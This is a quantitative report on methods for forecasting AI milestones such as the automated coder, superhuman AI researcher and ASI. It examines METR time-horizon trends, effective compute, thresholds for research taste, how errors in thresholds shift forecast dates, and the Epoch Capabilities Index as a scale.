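An example shows the size of the numbers. METR's January figures put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute rose 10,000-fold between the two. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's threshold was an 80% horizon of three work-years, 12.8 doublings above Claude Opus 4.5. If every doubling is equally hard (own arithmetic):

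- 3.5 to 214 minutes is 5.9 doublings
- 10,000-fold is four factors of ten, so each doubling takes 0.67 factors of ten, which is 4.7-fold
- 12.8 doublings take 8.6 factors of ten, so an AC needs about 400 million times the effective compute of Claude Opus 4.5
- at four factors of ten in 29 months, that takes 63 months

If each doubling instead needed 10% fewer factors of ten than the one before, 100,000 times would be enough.

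Multiplying 12.8 doublings by 4.9 months, the doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5, also gives 63 months. The growth rate of effective compute cancels out because the forecasters use it both to set the threshold and to work out when AI will reach it. This helps because nobody knows the rate well. The figures above imply 45-fold growth a year, while METR's simpler model assumes 13-fold, from a fivefold gain in software efficiency and a 2.6-fold gain in compute (own arithmetic).

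The forecasters use effective compute because a change of pace does not cancel out. A trend against dates leaves out both slower growth in compute and AI's help with research. A trend against effective compute lets them model both and keep the same threshold.

The human-only path was an approximation that became less accurate as AI became more useful, because it assumed that present progress was as fast as it would be without AI's help. The AI Futures Project dropped this assumption in August 2026 because it made the forecast too early. Suppose AI's help makes effective compute grow 20% faster than humans alone would manage, the horizon doubles three times a year, and an AC is 12 doublings away. Each calendar year then contains 1.2 years of human-only progress, so the AC is 4.8 human-only years away, or four calendar years. The old method would count each year's three doublings as one human-only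 year and place the AC four human-only years away. At 1.2 human-only years per calendar year, the forecast would be 3.3 years (own arithmetic).

Effective compute has a deeper problem as a scale. Software efficiency measures how much less training compute a company needs to reach the same capability, so a forecaster must already be able to tell when two models are equally capable. The group also increasingly doubts that one amount of training compute can summarise what determines a model's ability. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default, calculated from the logarithm of effective compute.

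### The share of coding that AI can automate

The December model uses the time horizon only to find the effective compute of an AC. The horizon keeps growing after that point, but it no longer directly affects the results. Any other estimate of the AC point could replace it, and in August the group added two alternatives, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift.

The automation curve determines how much AI helps before an AC arrives. It has the same S-shape as METR's success curve:

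**share automated = A × σ(v × (x − m))**

Here x is the number of factors of ten in effective compute, m is the midpoint of the curve and v its steepness. A is the level at which the curve flattens out, which the forecasters set at 1.05, or 105%. Two conditions determine m and v. The share must be 100% at the AC point, and today's share must match today's estimated coding uplift.

Suppose coding uplift is 1.6 today and an AC needs a million times today's effective compute. If automated tasks take no time and people do the rest, an uplift of 1.6 means that AI does 37.5% of the work (1 − 1/1.6). The fit is then (own arithmetic):

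- at the AC point, σ must be 1/1.05 = 0.952, so v × (x − m) = 3.0
- today, σ must be 0.375/1.05 = 0.357, so v × (x − m) = −0.59
- the bracketed term rises by 3.58 over six factors of ten, so v = 0.6
- after a thousandfold increase, half of the way, AI automates 81% of coding

At 81%, coders would work about five times as fast, but research would speed up much less. The model counts this gain as having five times as many coders working in parallel, which helps only about as much as making each coder 2.2 times as fast (own arithmetic: √5 ≈ 2.2). Experiments also need compute, which extra coding labour does not provide.

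The ceiling on coding automation is 105% only so that the curve can cross 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation but never reach it, and the model would have no AC point. The group calls that unrealistic because it would mean that people always remain better than AI at some important coding tasks. METR's simpler model deliberately uses a 100% ceiling to be conservative, so it forecasts 99% automation instead. The METR author calls 105% "somewhat arbitrary", and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish it from 101% or 110%.

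In the December version, the choice of ceiling had little effect on the AC point, because the horizon trend had already fixed it. The choice matters more in the August version that uses uplift, where the forecasters specify the present uplift and its growth rate, then read the AC point off the curve. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and a ceiling of 105% puts AC 36 months away. With the same present uplift and growth rate, a ceiling of 101% puts it 50 months away and a ceiling of 110% puts it 31 months away (own arithmetic). The three curves are almost identical today and differ mainly over the last few per cent of coding.

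### Placing the SAR by research taste

To place the SAR, the forecasters need a scale for research taste, the skill at choosing experiments. They assume that taste follows a bell curve among researchers and that each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1. In Lifland's December settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. A survey of 12 people roughly supported the constant factor within the human range.

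AI's taste climbs this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations for each factor of ten in effective compute. In Lifland's median case, every doubling of effective compute raises taste by about 19%, or 0.248 doublings. The distance from a median researcher to the best one is therefore (own arithmetic):

- log2(3.7) = 1.89 doublings of taste
- 1.89 / 0.248 = 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or about 200-fold
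- at 45-fold growth a year, 17 months

The distance from AC to SAR also depends on how good the AC's taste is. An AC with the taste of a median researcher would need the full 200-fold increase. An AC that started halfway up, at 1.55 standard deviations, would need only a 14-fold increase (own arithmetic). Under Kokotajlo's settings, AI makes coding about ten times as fast in May 2030. He checked the AI systems' taste at that point and found it equal to that of a median researcher at an AI company, which sounded about right to him.

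The forecasters had no direct series of measurements of AI's taste, so they estimated how fast it improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. That is a weak basis, because AI can go from average to expert quickly in a game but slowly in a skill with little feedback, and choosing experiments is more like the second. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves after seeing results from P-Zero Research's forthcoming test of taste. His new estimate shortens the 200-fold distance to about 120-fold. Kokotajlo's higher estimate shortens it to about 40-fold if the other settings stay the same (own arithmetic).

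Kokotajlo was uneasy about tying taste to a horizon at all. He was more comfortable guessing that taste will be improving significantly once AI speeds up coding 10 or 100 times than guessing which horizon corresponds to which level of skill at selecting experiments. The December model depends on the second kind of guess, because the AC's horizon sets its effective compute and the model measures every later point from that value.

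### Superintelligence and the step to general ability

The forecasters have no humans to compare an AI with once it passes the best ones, so they extend the human spread upwards. Their next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), must be above the best researcher at the company by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. With the best researcher at 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is at 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 = 9.3. If taste keeps growing by the same factor per standard deviation, a SIAR's taste is 3.7³, or about 51 times that of a median researcher. Going from a SAR to a SIAR takes about 15 more doublings of effective compute, or about 38,000-fold, before allowing for the limits on taste that the forecasters also include (own arithmetic).

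On a bell curve, about one person in 10^20 is at least 9.3 standard deviations above the median (own arithmetic), and 10^20 is far more people than have ever lived. The forecasters therefore imagine an unlimited number of researchers drawn from parallel Earths. The definition is exact, but no comparison with real people can show that an AI meets it, or that taste still rises by the same factor so far outside the range of real researchers.

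Artificial superintelligence (ASI) applies the same rule to virtually all cognitive tasks, with the median professional in place of the median researcher. A larger profession would raise the threshold. The best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million about 4.75, so the rule would require 9.3 standard deviations in a profession of 1,000 and 14.3 in a profession of a million (own arithmetic). The forecasters therefore imagine that everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for each job, so that the comparison group is the same size for every job.

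The simulation does not measure performance on the remote-work jobs that define TED-AI. The forecasters instead guess how far an AI's research taste would have to exceed a SAR's, a step they call "very rough". They measure this gap in jumps as large as the one from the median to the best researcher. Each extra jump corresponds to another 200-fold increase in effective compute, or 17 months at a steady 45-fold a year (own arithmetic).

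One argument for a short distance is that TED-AI's definition allows three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. A system that can do all of the company's AI research could spend those months training itself, or a successor, to do accounting or legal work. But that training needs examples and feedback from those jobs, which good taste in machine-learning experiments does not provide. The argument supports a short wait between SAR and TED-AI better than it supports any particular number of jumps.

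### Thresholds anchored to the brain

Earlier forecasters also used effective compute as the scale, but they began by estimating how much advanced AI would need. Cotra based her estimate on the human brain. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson used the same anchor for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, then placed a weaker milestone below it, AI that can do 20% of them. The gap between the two is the extra effective compute that the stronger AI needs. Dividing that gap by the average speed of progress gives roughly the time between the milestones. For example, if the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the milestones would be four years apart (own arithmetic).

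Davidson starts with full automation and works down to partial automation, whereas the AI Futures Model starts with full automation of coding and works up to general ability. Davidson therefore does not have to extrapolate from research to other work, but his estimate for full automation depends on how well a comparison with the brain predicts what a machine needs. The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence, but brain-based forecasts have held up fairly well. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, and with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The method for estimating the requirement stayed the same, but progress towards it was faster than he had expected.

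Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), also links compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. In an optional module, investors are unsure of that link and revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do. This describes a forecaster's situation more realistically than a fixed threshold does, because forecasters also learn where a milestone lies as AI advances.

### A scale with the milestones stipulated

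Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simply chooses the positions. He sets present capability at 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1, and places AGI at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80. He calls the values illustrative. Without any feedback from AI to AI research, capability x grows at a rate r × (1 − x)², so progress slows near the limit, and the time to reach a given level is

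**years = x / (r × (1 − x))**

Burtsev chooses r so that AGI arrives in 2050, which is broadly in line with expert surveys. Since he starts in 2026, r = 1/24, and ASI arrives 0.8 / (0.2 / 24) = 96 years after 2026, in 2122. He then adds feedback of varying strength, with a half-year delay before better AI improves the research that produces its successor.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
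|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Stronger feedback brings ASI forward by more years than AGI. This holds whatever positions are chosen for the two milestones, because feedback saves some time at every point on the scale and the savings add up. Forecasters who nearly agree on the date of AGI can therefore still be decades apart on the date of ASI.

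The lengths of the gaps do depend on where the milestones are placed. With no feedback, moving ASI from 0.80 to 0.70 would shorten the wait after AGI from 72 years to 32, and moving it to 0.90 would lengthen it to 192 (own arithmetic). The paper gives no reason to prefer any of these values, and Burtsev states that the dates are not forecasts. Capability, which he defines as the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, could in principle be measured, but researchers would still have to find out where AGI belongs on that scale.

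Feedback in his model becomes self-amplifying when each gain in AI's research ability adds more progress than the growing difficulty of research takes away. That can happen at any level of capability. At a strength of 3, the self-amplifying period ends well before AGI, and at 15 it continues past ASI. A forecaster who treats a milestone such as AGI as the sign that feedback has become self-amplifying could therefore misjudge when that happens.

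### Which placements rest on measurement

Only the bottom of the scale comes directly from tests. The table sorts the placements by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Placement | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | METR's tasks | measured, with wide intervals |
| Effective compute of present and past models | simulated research path and a capability measure | estimated |
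| Horizon an AC needs | forecasters' judgement | assumed |
| Effective compute of an AC | measured trend extended to the assumed horizon | estimated, given that assumption |
| Ceiling of the automation curve | chosen so that full automation exists | assumed |
| SAR | speed of AI's progress through the human range on other measures | estimated |
| SIAR and ASI | twice the gap between median and best humans | assumed by definition |
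| TED-AI | guessed number of jumps above a SAR | assumed |
| AGI and ASI in Burtsev's paper | chosen for illustration | assumed |

The SAR is the most likely to move up this list, because researchers can give people and AI systems the same research decisions and compare how well their choices work out. P-Zero Research has begun doing this. TED-AI would need similar tests in many other professions, and an estimate of the effective compute each profession takes. The AC's horizon could also become an estimate if an AI company recorded how much coding its systems complete without engineers at each horizon, but the record would lack its highest values until an AC exists.

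## How an error in a threshold moves the date

The time horizon that an automated coder (AC) needs is a guess, and the AI Futures forecasters' guesses in April 2026 were one work-year and 125. The date formula shows how much a wrong guess costs. Suppose a forecaster uses one threshold and the true one is k times as high:

- forecast date = start + doubling time × log2(threshold / current horizon)
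- true date = start + doubling time × log2(k × threshold / current horizon)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the true date is later than the forecast by

**error = doubling time × log2(k)**

Under steady exponential growth, the error in the date depends only on the doubling time and the ratio between the mistaken and correct thresholds, not on the current horizon or the size of the threshold. Mistaking one work-month for two therefore shifts the date by exactly as much as mistaking 100 work-years for 200. The table gives the error in months (own arithmetic).

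| Threshold wrong by a factor of | Doublings | 3-month doubling time | 4-month doubling time | 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 20 | 27 | 47 |

The same rule applies when the threshold and the measured horizon assume different success rates. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so comparing a 50% horizon with a threshold meant for 80% success gives a date 8 to 10 months too early at a four-month doubling time (own arithmetic).

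Converting a threshold between success rates can introduce an error. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, forecasts horizons at the end of 2026 for software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It gives a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, and notes that the 90% figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Horizons of two work-years and two workdays, for example, differ by a factor of 250. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is only 9 to 16 times the 90% horizon, for slopes β between 1 and 0.8. Converting a 90% threshold for such tasks with METR's slopes would therefore give a result that is off by a factor of 16 to 28, or 16 to 19 months at a four-month doubling time (own arithmetic).

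### The published thresholds for a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic count a work-month as 160 hours and a work-year as 2,000. Lifland's 80% interval for the superhuman coder (SC) threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 15,000, or 13.9 doublings. At their doubling time of 4.5 months, those doublings take 62 months. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the horizon would reach the low end in September 2028 and the high end in November 2033. Jurkovic's interval, 16 hours to two work-years, covers eight doublings, or 36 months, from June 2027 to June 2030 (own arithmetic).

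An interval that looks too wide to be useful when measured in hours of work thus corresponds to about five years on the calendar. This is the main advantage of a logarithmic scale, but it holds only while the doubling time stays short and constant.

### When doublings get shorter or longer

The two forecasters' median thresholds, 1.5 work-months and ten work-years, differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. The table shows how far this difference moves the date on each of the three curves in their simulation, starting from the same horizon and the same first doubling of 4.5 months. It leaves out AI's help with research and the extra time for cost and speed (own arithmetic).

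| Shape of the curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 | 8 months |
| Constant doubling time | December 2028 | April 2031 | 28 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | February 2031 | March 2039 | 8 years |

On the accelerating curve, the doubling time has already fallen from 4.5 months to 1.6 by the time the horizon reaches 250 hours, and the next 6.3 doublings are shorter still. For a small error, the simple rule still works if the forecaster uses the doubling time near the threshold instead of today's. For a large error, the direction also matters. If the true threshold is 100 work-years instead of ten, the accelerating curve reaches it 2.4 months later. If it is one work-year, the curve reaches it 3.4 months earlier. Even an infinite threshold adds only 8 months, because the curve becomes infinite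 in December 2028 (own arithmetic).

Lifland relied on this when he chose his distribution. He would have liked more weight on very long horizons for the real-work threshold, but did not think it mattered much because he expected the trend to be "pretty superexponential" once horizons reached years. His uncertainty about the threshold would therefore look larger to someone who expects steady growth.

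In the original time-horizon simulation, both forecasters' medians fell in 2027 although their thresholds differed 80-fold. The upper ends of their 80% intervals were six years apart, at 2033 for Jurkovic and 2039 for Lifland. This is probably because runs with accelerating growth pass both thresholds in quick succession, while runs with constant or slowing growth take years to get from one to the other. The forecasters' other inputs also differed a little, so the thresholds may not explain the whole gap.

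Slower growth in computing power would make a threshold error move the date further. With a four-month doubling time, a tenfold error moves the date by 13 months, but if progress halves its pace in 2029, the same error moves it by 27 months from then on (own arithmetic). The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about AC on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if AC began to look further away, partly because compute and staff would grow more slowly in those later years.

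### The April 2026 revision

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his AC threshold from three work-years to one and his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for AC moved about 18 months earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The revision is a rare chance to compare the rule with a forecaster's actual change of date.

The threshold cut is log2(3) = 1.6 doublings. The rest of the comparison needs a starting point, for which Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 49 minutes will do. It lies 12.8 doublings below three work-years and 11.3 below one. The simple formula can divide the change in two ways (own arithmetic):

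- Doubling time first: 12.8 × 1.5 months = 19.3 months, then threshold: 1.6 × 4 = 6.3 months
- Threshold first: 1.6 × 5.5 = 8.7 months, then doubling time: 11.3 × 1.5 = 16.9 months

Both orders add up to about 26 months. The threshold cut accounts for 6 or 9 of them, depending on the order, because removing 1.6 doublings saves more time when doublings are slow. Neither order is more correct, so anyone who attributes a number of months to the threshold cut needs to specify what else had already changed.

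The formula's 26 months is also 8 more than the actual shift. The two need not match, for several reasons. In Kokotajlo's model, each doubling needs less effective compute than the last. The doublings between one and three work-years come at the end of the path, when AI is already speeding up research, so they are among the shortest. Slower growth in compute and staff tends to lengthen them. The model also runs many simulations with different inputs, and the median date across runs need not equal the date from the median inputs. The published date includes the forecaster's own judgement as well. In December, Lifland moved his model's median AC date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. At a doubling time of 5.5 months, that adjustment is as large as a tenfold increase in the threshold (own arithmetic).

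In the AI Futures Model, raising the threshold from one work-year to 125 delays AC by about 14 months. That is 7 doublings at an average of 2 months each, so the 1.6 doublings between one and three work-years would take a little over 3 months at that average. They come earlier than most of the 7, so they probably take somewhat longer. By this rough estimate (own arithmetic), the threshold cut probably explains between 3 and 6 of the 18 months.

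Lifland's forecast supports the view that the shorter doubling time caused most of the shift in dates. The AI Futures Project lists no change to his threshold, yet his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's. His doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4.5. His threshold of 125 work-years was 18 doublings away, so taking one month off each doubling brings the date forward by 18 months (own arithmetic). This matches the actual shift closely, but partly by luck, since his model does not use a constant doubling time either.

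The forecast date can depend heavily on the unmeasured part of the path, as the AI Futures Project's comment thread on the same update shows. One forecaster's median date for the full automation of AI research was early 2031, two years earlier than before. A reader calculated that a doubling time of 125 days leads to an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than the forecaster had previously expected. The other year and a half had to come from growth faster than a 125-day doubling time or from a shorter stretch between a one-month horizon and full automation. In reply, the forecaster listed faster progress, more acceleration from AI, and an earlier start to superexponential growth. None of these changes the threshold, but the last two reduce how far a given threshold error moves the date.

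### Uncertainty in the threshold and in the doubling time

Under steady growth, the time to a milestone is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so the uncertainty in each is multiplied by the other. Lifland's 2025 threshold interval implies that the SC is 9.3 to 23.2 doublings away, and his 80% interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. The calculation below assumes log-normal distributions and no acceleration (own arithmetic).

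| What varies | Months to an SC, 80% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold only, doubling time 4.5 months | 42 to 104 | 62 |
| Doubling time only, threshold ten work-years | 41 to 147 | 106 |
| Both, independently | about 33 to 157 | about 124 |

The threshold varies by a factor of 15,000 and the doubling time by a factor of less than 4, but the doubling time adds more uncertainty to the date because it applies to all 16 doublings. The threshold alone gives a range of 62 months, and the doubling time alone gives 106. Both inputs are rarely extreme in the same direction at once, so the combined range is smaller than the sum, at approximately √(62² + 106²), or 123 months. Halving the uncertainty about the threshold would narrow it only to about 110 months, while halving the uncertainty about the doubling time would narrow it to about 82.

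With better measurements, the threshold is now probably a larger source of disagreement than the doubling time among forecasters who expect steady growth. METR's fits since 2023 and since 2024 give doubling times between 2.9 and 4.3 months. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in March 2026. From there, Kokotajlo's AC threshold of one work-year is 9 doublings away and Lifland's AC threshold is 16. At a four-month doubling time, using Lifland's threshold instead of Kokotajlo's moves the date back 28 months. Switching between the two fitted doubling times moves the date by 12 months with Kokotajlo's threshold and 22 with Lifland's (own arithmetic). The actual doubling time could fall outside the range of the two fits.

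Both calculations treat the threshold and the doubling time as separate unknowns, but in the AI Futures Project's December update Kokotajlo doubted that he could change one without changing the other. To illustrate the effect of a link between them with invented numbers, suppose the doubling time is either 3 or 5 months, and AC needs either one work-year or ten. The table gives the months to AC from a four-hour 80% horizon (own arithmetic).

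| Doubling time | One work-year | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 | 37 |
| 5 months | 45 | 61 |

If fast growth comes from heavy practice on tasks like METR's, which may add less general ability, it goes with the high threshold, and the only possible dates are 37 and 45 months away, a gap of 8 months. If instead a forecaster concludes from the same impressive model that growth is faster and that the threshold for AC is lower, fast growth goes with the low threshold, and the possible dates are 27 and 61 months away. A forecaster who draws the two inputs independently will report too much uncertainty in the first case and too little in the second. Kokotajlo's December remark is compatible with the first link, while his April revision, which lowered both numbers at once, seems to fit the second.

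The shape of the curve and the threshold also depend on each other. In Kokotajlo's interpretation, a model that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. He argues that anyone who insists on a steady exponential needs a different interpretation. The threshold may then differ as well.

This weakens his exponential forecast of 2034 for AC, which is five years later than his preferred one, because he changed the curve but not the threshold. By the simple rule, at his doubling time of 5.5 months, lowering the threshold from three work-years to one work-month to match the new interpretation would remove 28 months of that difference. Removing all five years would require a threshold of about three hours, which current models have already passed (own arithmetic). So reinterpreting the horizon could plausibly remove part of the difference, but not all of it.

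### The time between two milestones

For two milestones on the same scale, subtracting one date from the other gives

**interval = doubling time × log2(higher threshold / lower threshold)**

The interval between two threshold dates does not depend on the starting horizon. Going from a horizon of one work-month to one work-year takes 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at a four-month doubling time, whether the current horizon is four hours or eight. An error that changes both thresholds by the same factor does not affect the interval either. If a forecaster sets both thresholds in the hours of a company's own engineers and forgets that METR's contractors may need 5 to 18 times as long, both dates will be 9 to 17 months too early at the same doubling time, but the interval between them will be right (own arithmetic).

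The formula uses the doubling time between the two thresholds, which may differ from today's. On Lifland and Jurkovic's accelerating curve, going from one work-month to one work-year takes about 5 months, while going from 10 work-years to 120, also a twelvefold increase, takes 2.5 months (own arithmetic).

The AI Futures Project's model measures later milestones from the AC's effective compute, so an error in the AC threshold shifts all of them by nearly the same amount of effective compute. Consistent with this, the project's medians for AC and TED-AI both moved about a year and a half earlier in its April revision.

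An error in the AC threshold can also change the time between AC and later milestones if it moves AC into a period when effective compute grows at a different rate. The 200-fold increase in effective compute that separates a median researcher's taste from the best researcher's takes 17 months at 45-fold growth a year. If a higher AC threshold delays that increase until progress is half as fast, it takes 33 months (own arithmetic).

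### Which errors show up before the milestone

Forecasters can find out within a year or two that they have the wrong doubling time. In 12 months, the horizon grows eightfold if it doubles every 4 months and 3.3-fold if it doubles every 7. After 18 months, the two predictions differ by a factor of almost 4 (own arithmetic). A single measurement can be off by that much, but results from several models together usually show which doubling time is right. The AI Futures forecasters published a doubling time of 5.5 months in December 2025 and replaced it three months later, after METR's new task suite and results for three more models came out. This check stops working once horizons are too long for METR's tasks to measure.

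A threshold cannot be tested this way while the horizon is still below it. A horizon of 16 hours is consistent with AC needing one work-year or 125. If the horizon passes a threshold and the milestone does not follow, the threshold was too low. Jurkovic's SC threshold will be the first published threshold to face this test. At a four-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would go from four hours to his median of 250 hours by March 2028. If no SC followed after the few months he allows for cost and speed, the median of the remaining part of his distribution would be about 1,100 hours, which is about two more doublings, or 8 months (own arithmetic). The forecast would then keep moving later by a few months at a time, even though the trend had not changed.

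For anyone preparing for the milestone, a threshold that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, because it gives no warning. If Lifland's trend is right but AC needs a horizon of one work-year instead of his 125, AC would arrive 28 months before his forecast at a four-month doubling time, even though every horizon measured until then had matched his trend.

Even after AC arrives, forecasters may not be able to tell exactly how wrong the threshold was, because the milestone has no clear moment of arrival. One reader of the April update suggested that AI might speed up development 10 or 100 times before engineers become dispensable. If time horizons doubled every four months and forecasters could date AC only to within a year, they could place its horizon only to within three doublings, a factor of 8 (own arithmetic).

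The group's August update partly avoids the problem by using a scale on which the threshold is easier to judge. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 today and 20 at AC, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, so AC is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, away. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at AC instead of 20, which adds less than 4 months (own arithmetic). The AI Futures Project accordingly calls the AC threshold much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons.

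On this scale, however, the main problem is that the starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and that figure comes from a METR study that probably understated uplift. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. Because the formula uses uplift minus 1, AC is 44 months away if the starting value is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4 (own arithmetic). An error in the starting value moves the date just as an error in the threshold does, but a company could reduce the error in the starting value now by running a controlled trial with its own engineers.

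## Composite capability indices as the scale

METR's suite runs out of tasks at about 16 hours, and measurements of current coding uplift differ. A composite index combines many tests into one score per model, and its maintainers can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### One score per model

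Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind the index, with funding from Google DeepMind. They assume that each model has a single ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's success curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises from near 0% to near 100% as ability grows. Nobody observes C directly, so the fitting program infers it from the scores. Educational testers use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

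Suppose all slopes are 1 and models X and Y have no benchmark in common. The scores are invented (own arithmetic):

- X scores 73% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0, so its ability is 1.
- Y scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so its ability equals the difficulty of that benchmark.
- Z took both. Its 88% on the easy one gives it an ability of 2, and its 27% on the hard one then gives that benchmark a difficulty of 3.
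- Y's ability is therefore 3, two units above X's.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer results. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index also uses Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of plausible values for each model.

The scores alone do not determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes halved. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead sets the scale of the public index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit there is about 24 points on the public index (this report's calculation, using the June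 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Model | Release | Score in the paper | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 |

The value for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page about it. In the same month, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had grown 14 points a year since September 2024. Ho and colleagues had found a rate of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year (own arithmetic). When they refitted the index 100 times with random benchmarks left out, the median rate was 0.54. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

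### What would give 180 a meaning

At 14 points a year, the frontier would reach 180 about 11 months after Astra and 200 after 28 months (own arithmetic). Nothing in the index indicates which of these values, if either, corresponds to AGI. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves", and the scale has no maximum. A forecaster can date a milestone only by tying an index value to something outside the index.

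People's scores on the same benchmarks are the obvious candidate. Rearranging the formula turns any score p into an ability:

**C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α**

On WinoGrande, where D is 0 and α is 1, a group of people who scored 90% would have an ability of 2.2, just below o1. If they scored 95%, their ability would be 2.9, well above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, those five percentage points move the anchor by 16 months (own arithmetic). A harder benchmark would avoid this sensitivity, but the same people would then get a different ability. People complete most of OSWorld's simple computer tasks, but few could solve any of the advanced mathematics problems in FrontierMath. A scale fitted to language models therefore has no single place for humans, and an average over benchmarks depends on which benchmarks are included.

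Human scores are a better anchor for a narrow milestone such as the automated coder (AC), because the forecaster can use coding benchmarks alone. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these indices cannot show long-term trends within a domain, because they reuse the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. A forecaster could compare today's models with engineers on such an index, but could not extrapolate it to predict when AI will catch up.

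A forecaster could also choose the value at which an important benchmark saturates. The S-curve never reaches 100%, so the forecaster needs a cut-off such as 95%, which lies 2.94 / α above the benchmark's difficulty, where α is the slope. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5, the cut-off is at an ability of 4.0 if the slope is 2 and 3.2 if it is 4, a difference of about 16 months (own arithmetic). The slope and difficulty are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, which are the ones a forecaster would want to use. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated those difficulties, because few models had scored well enough to show where the curve rises. Saturation is also weak evidence about a milestone unless the benchmark resembles it. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always passed RE-Bench's problems, but forecasters still placed the AC years away.

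### Converting the index into hours

Time horizons have units that people understand, so Ho and colleagues fitted a line between a model's ability and the logarithm of its METR horizon. They used about 60% of the models for the fit and the rest to check it. The result, in minutes, is

**time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

The fit has an R² of 0.85, so ability accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Among individual benchmarks with enough data for the same fit, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average, even though it consists of software tasks.

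The table checks the line against METR's original measurements (own arithmetic from the published scores).

| Model | Ability | Horizon from the line | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 min | 5.4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

The line puts both Claude models too low, Opus 4 by a factor of two, and the two newest OpenAI models somewhat too high. This pattern is probably systematic, since Ho and colleagues also found that recent Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. METR's tasks also reward coding skill, so the same index value corresponds to a longer horizon for models from a company that concentrates on code.

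An R² of 0.85 also overstates the strength of the relation, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. The fit would be looser among models from the same year, where forecasters most need it to be close.

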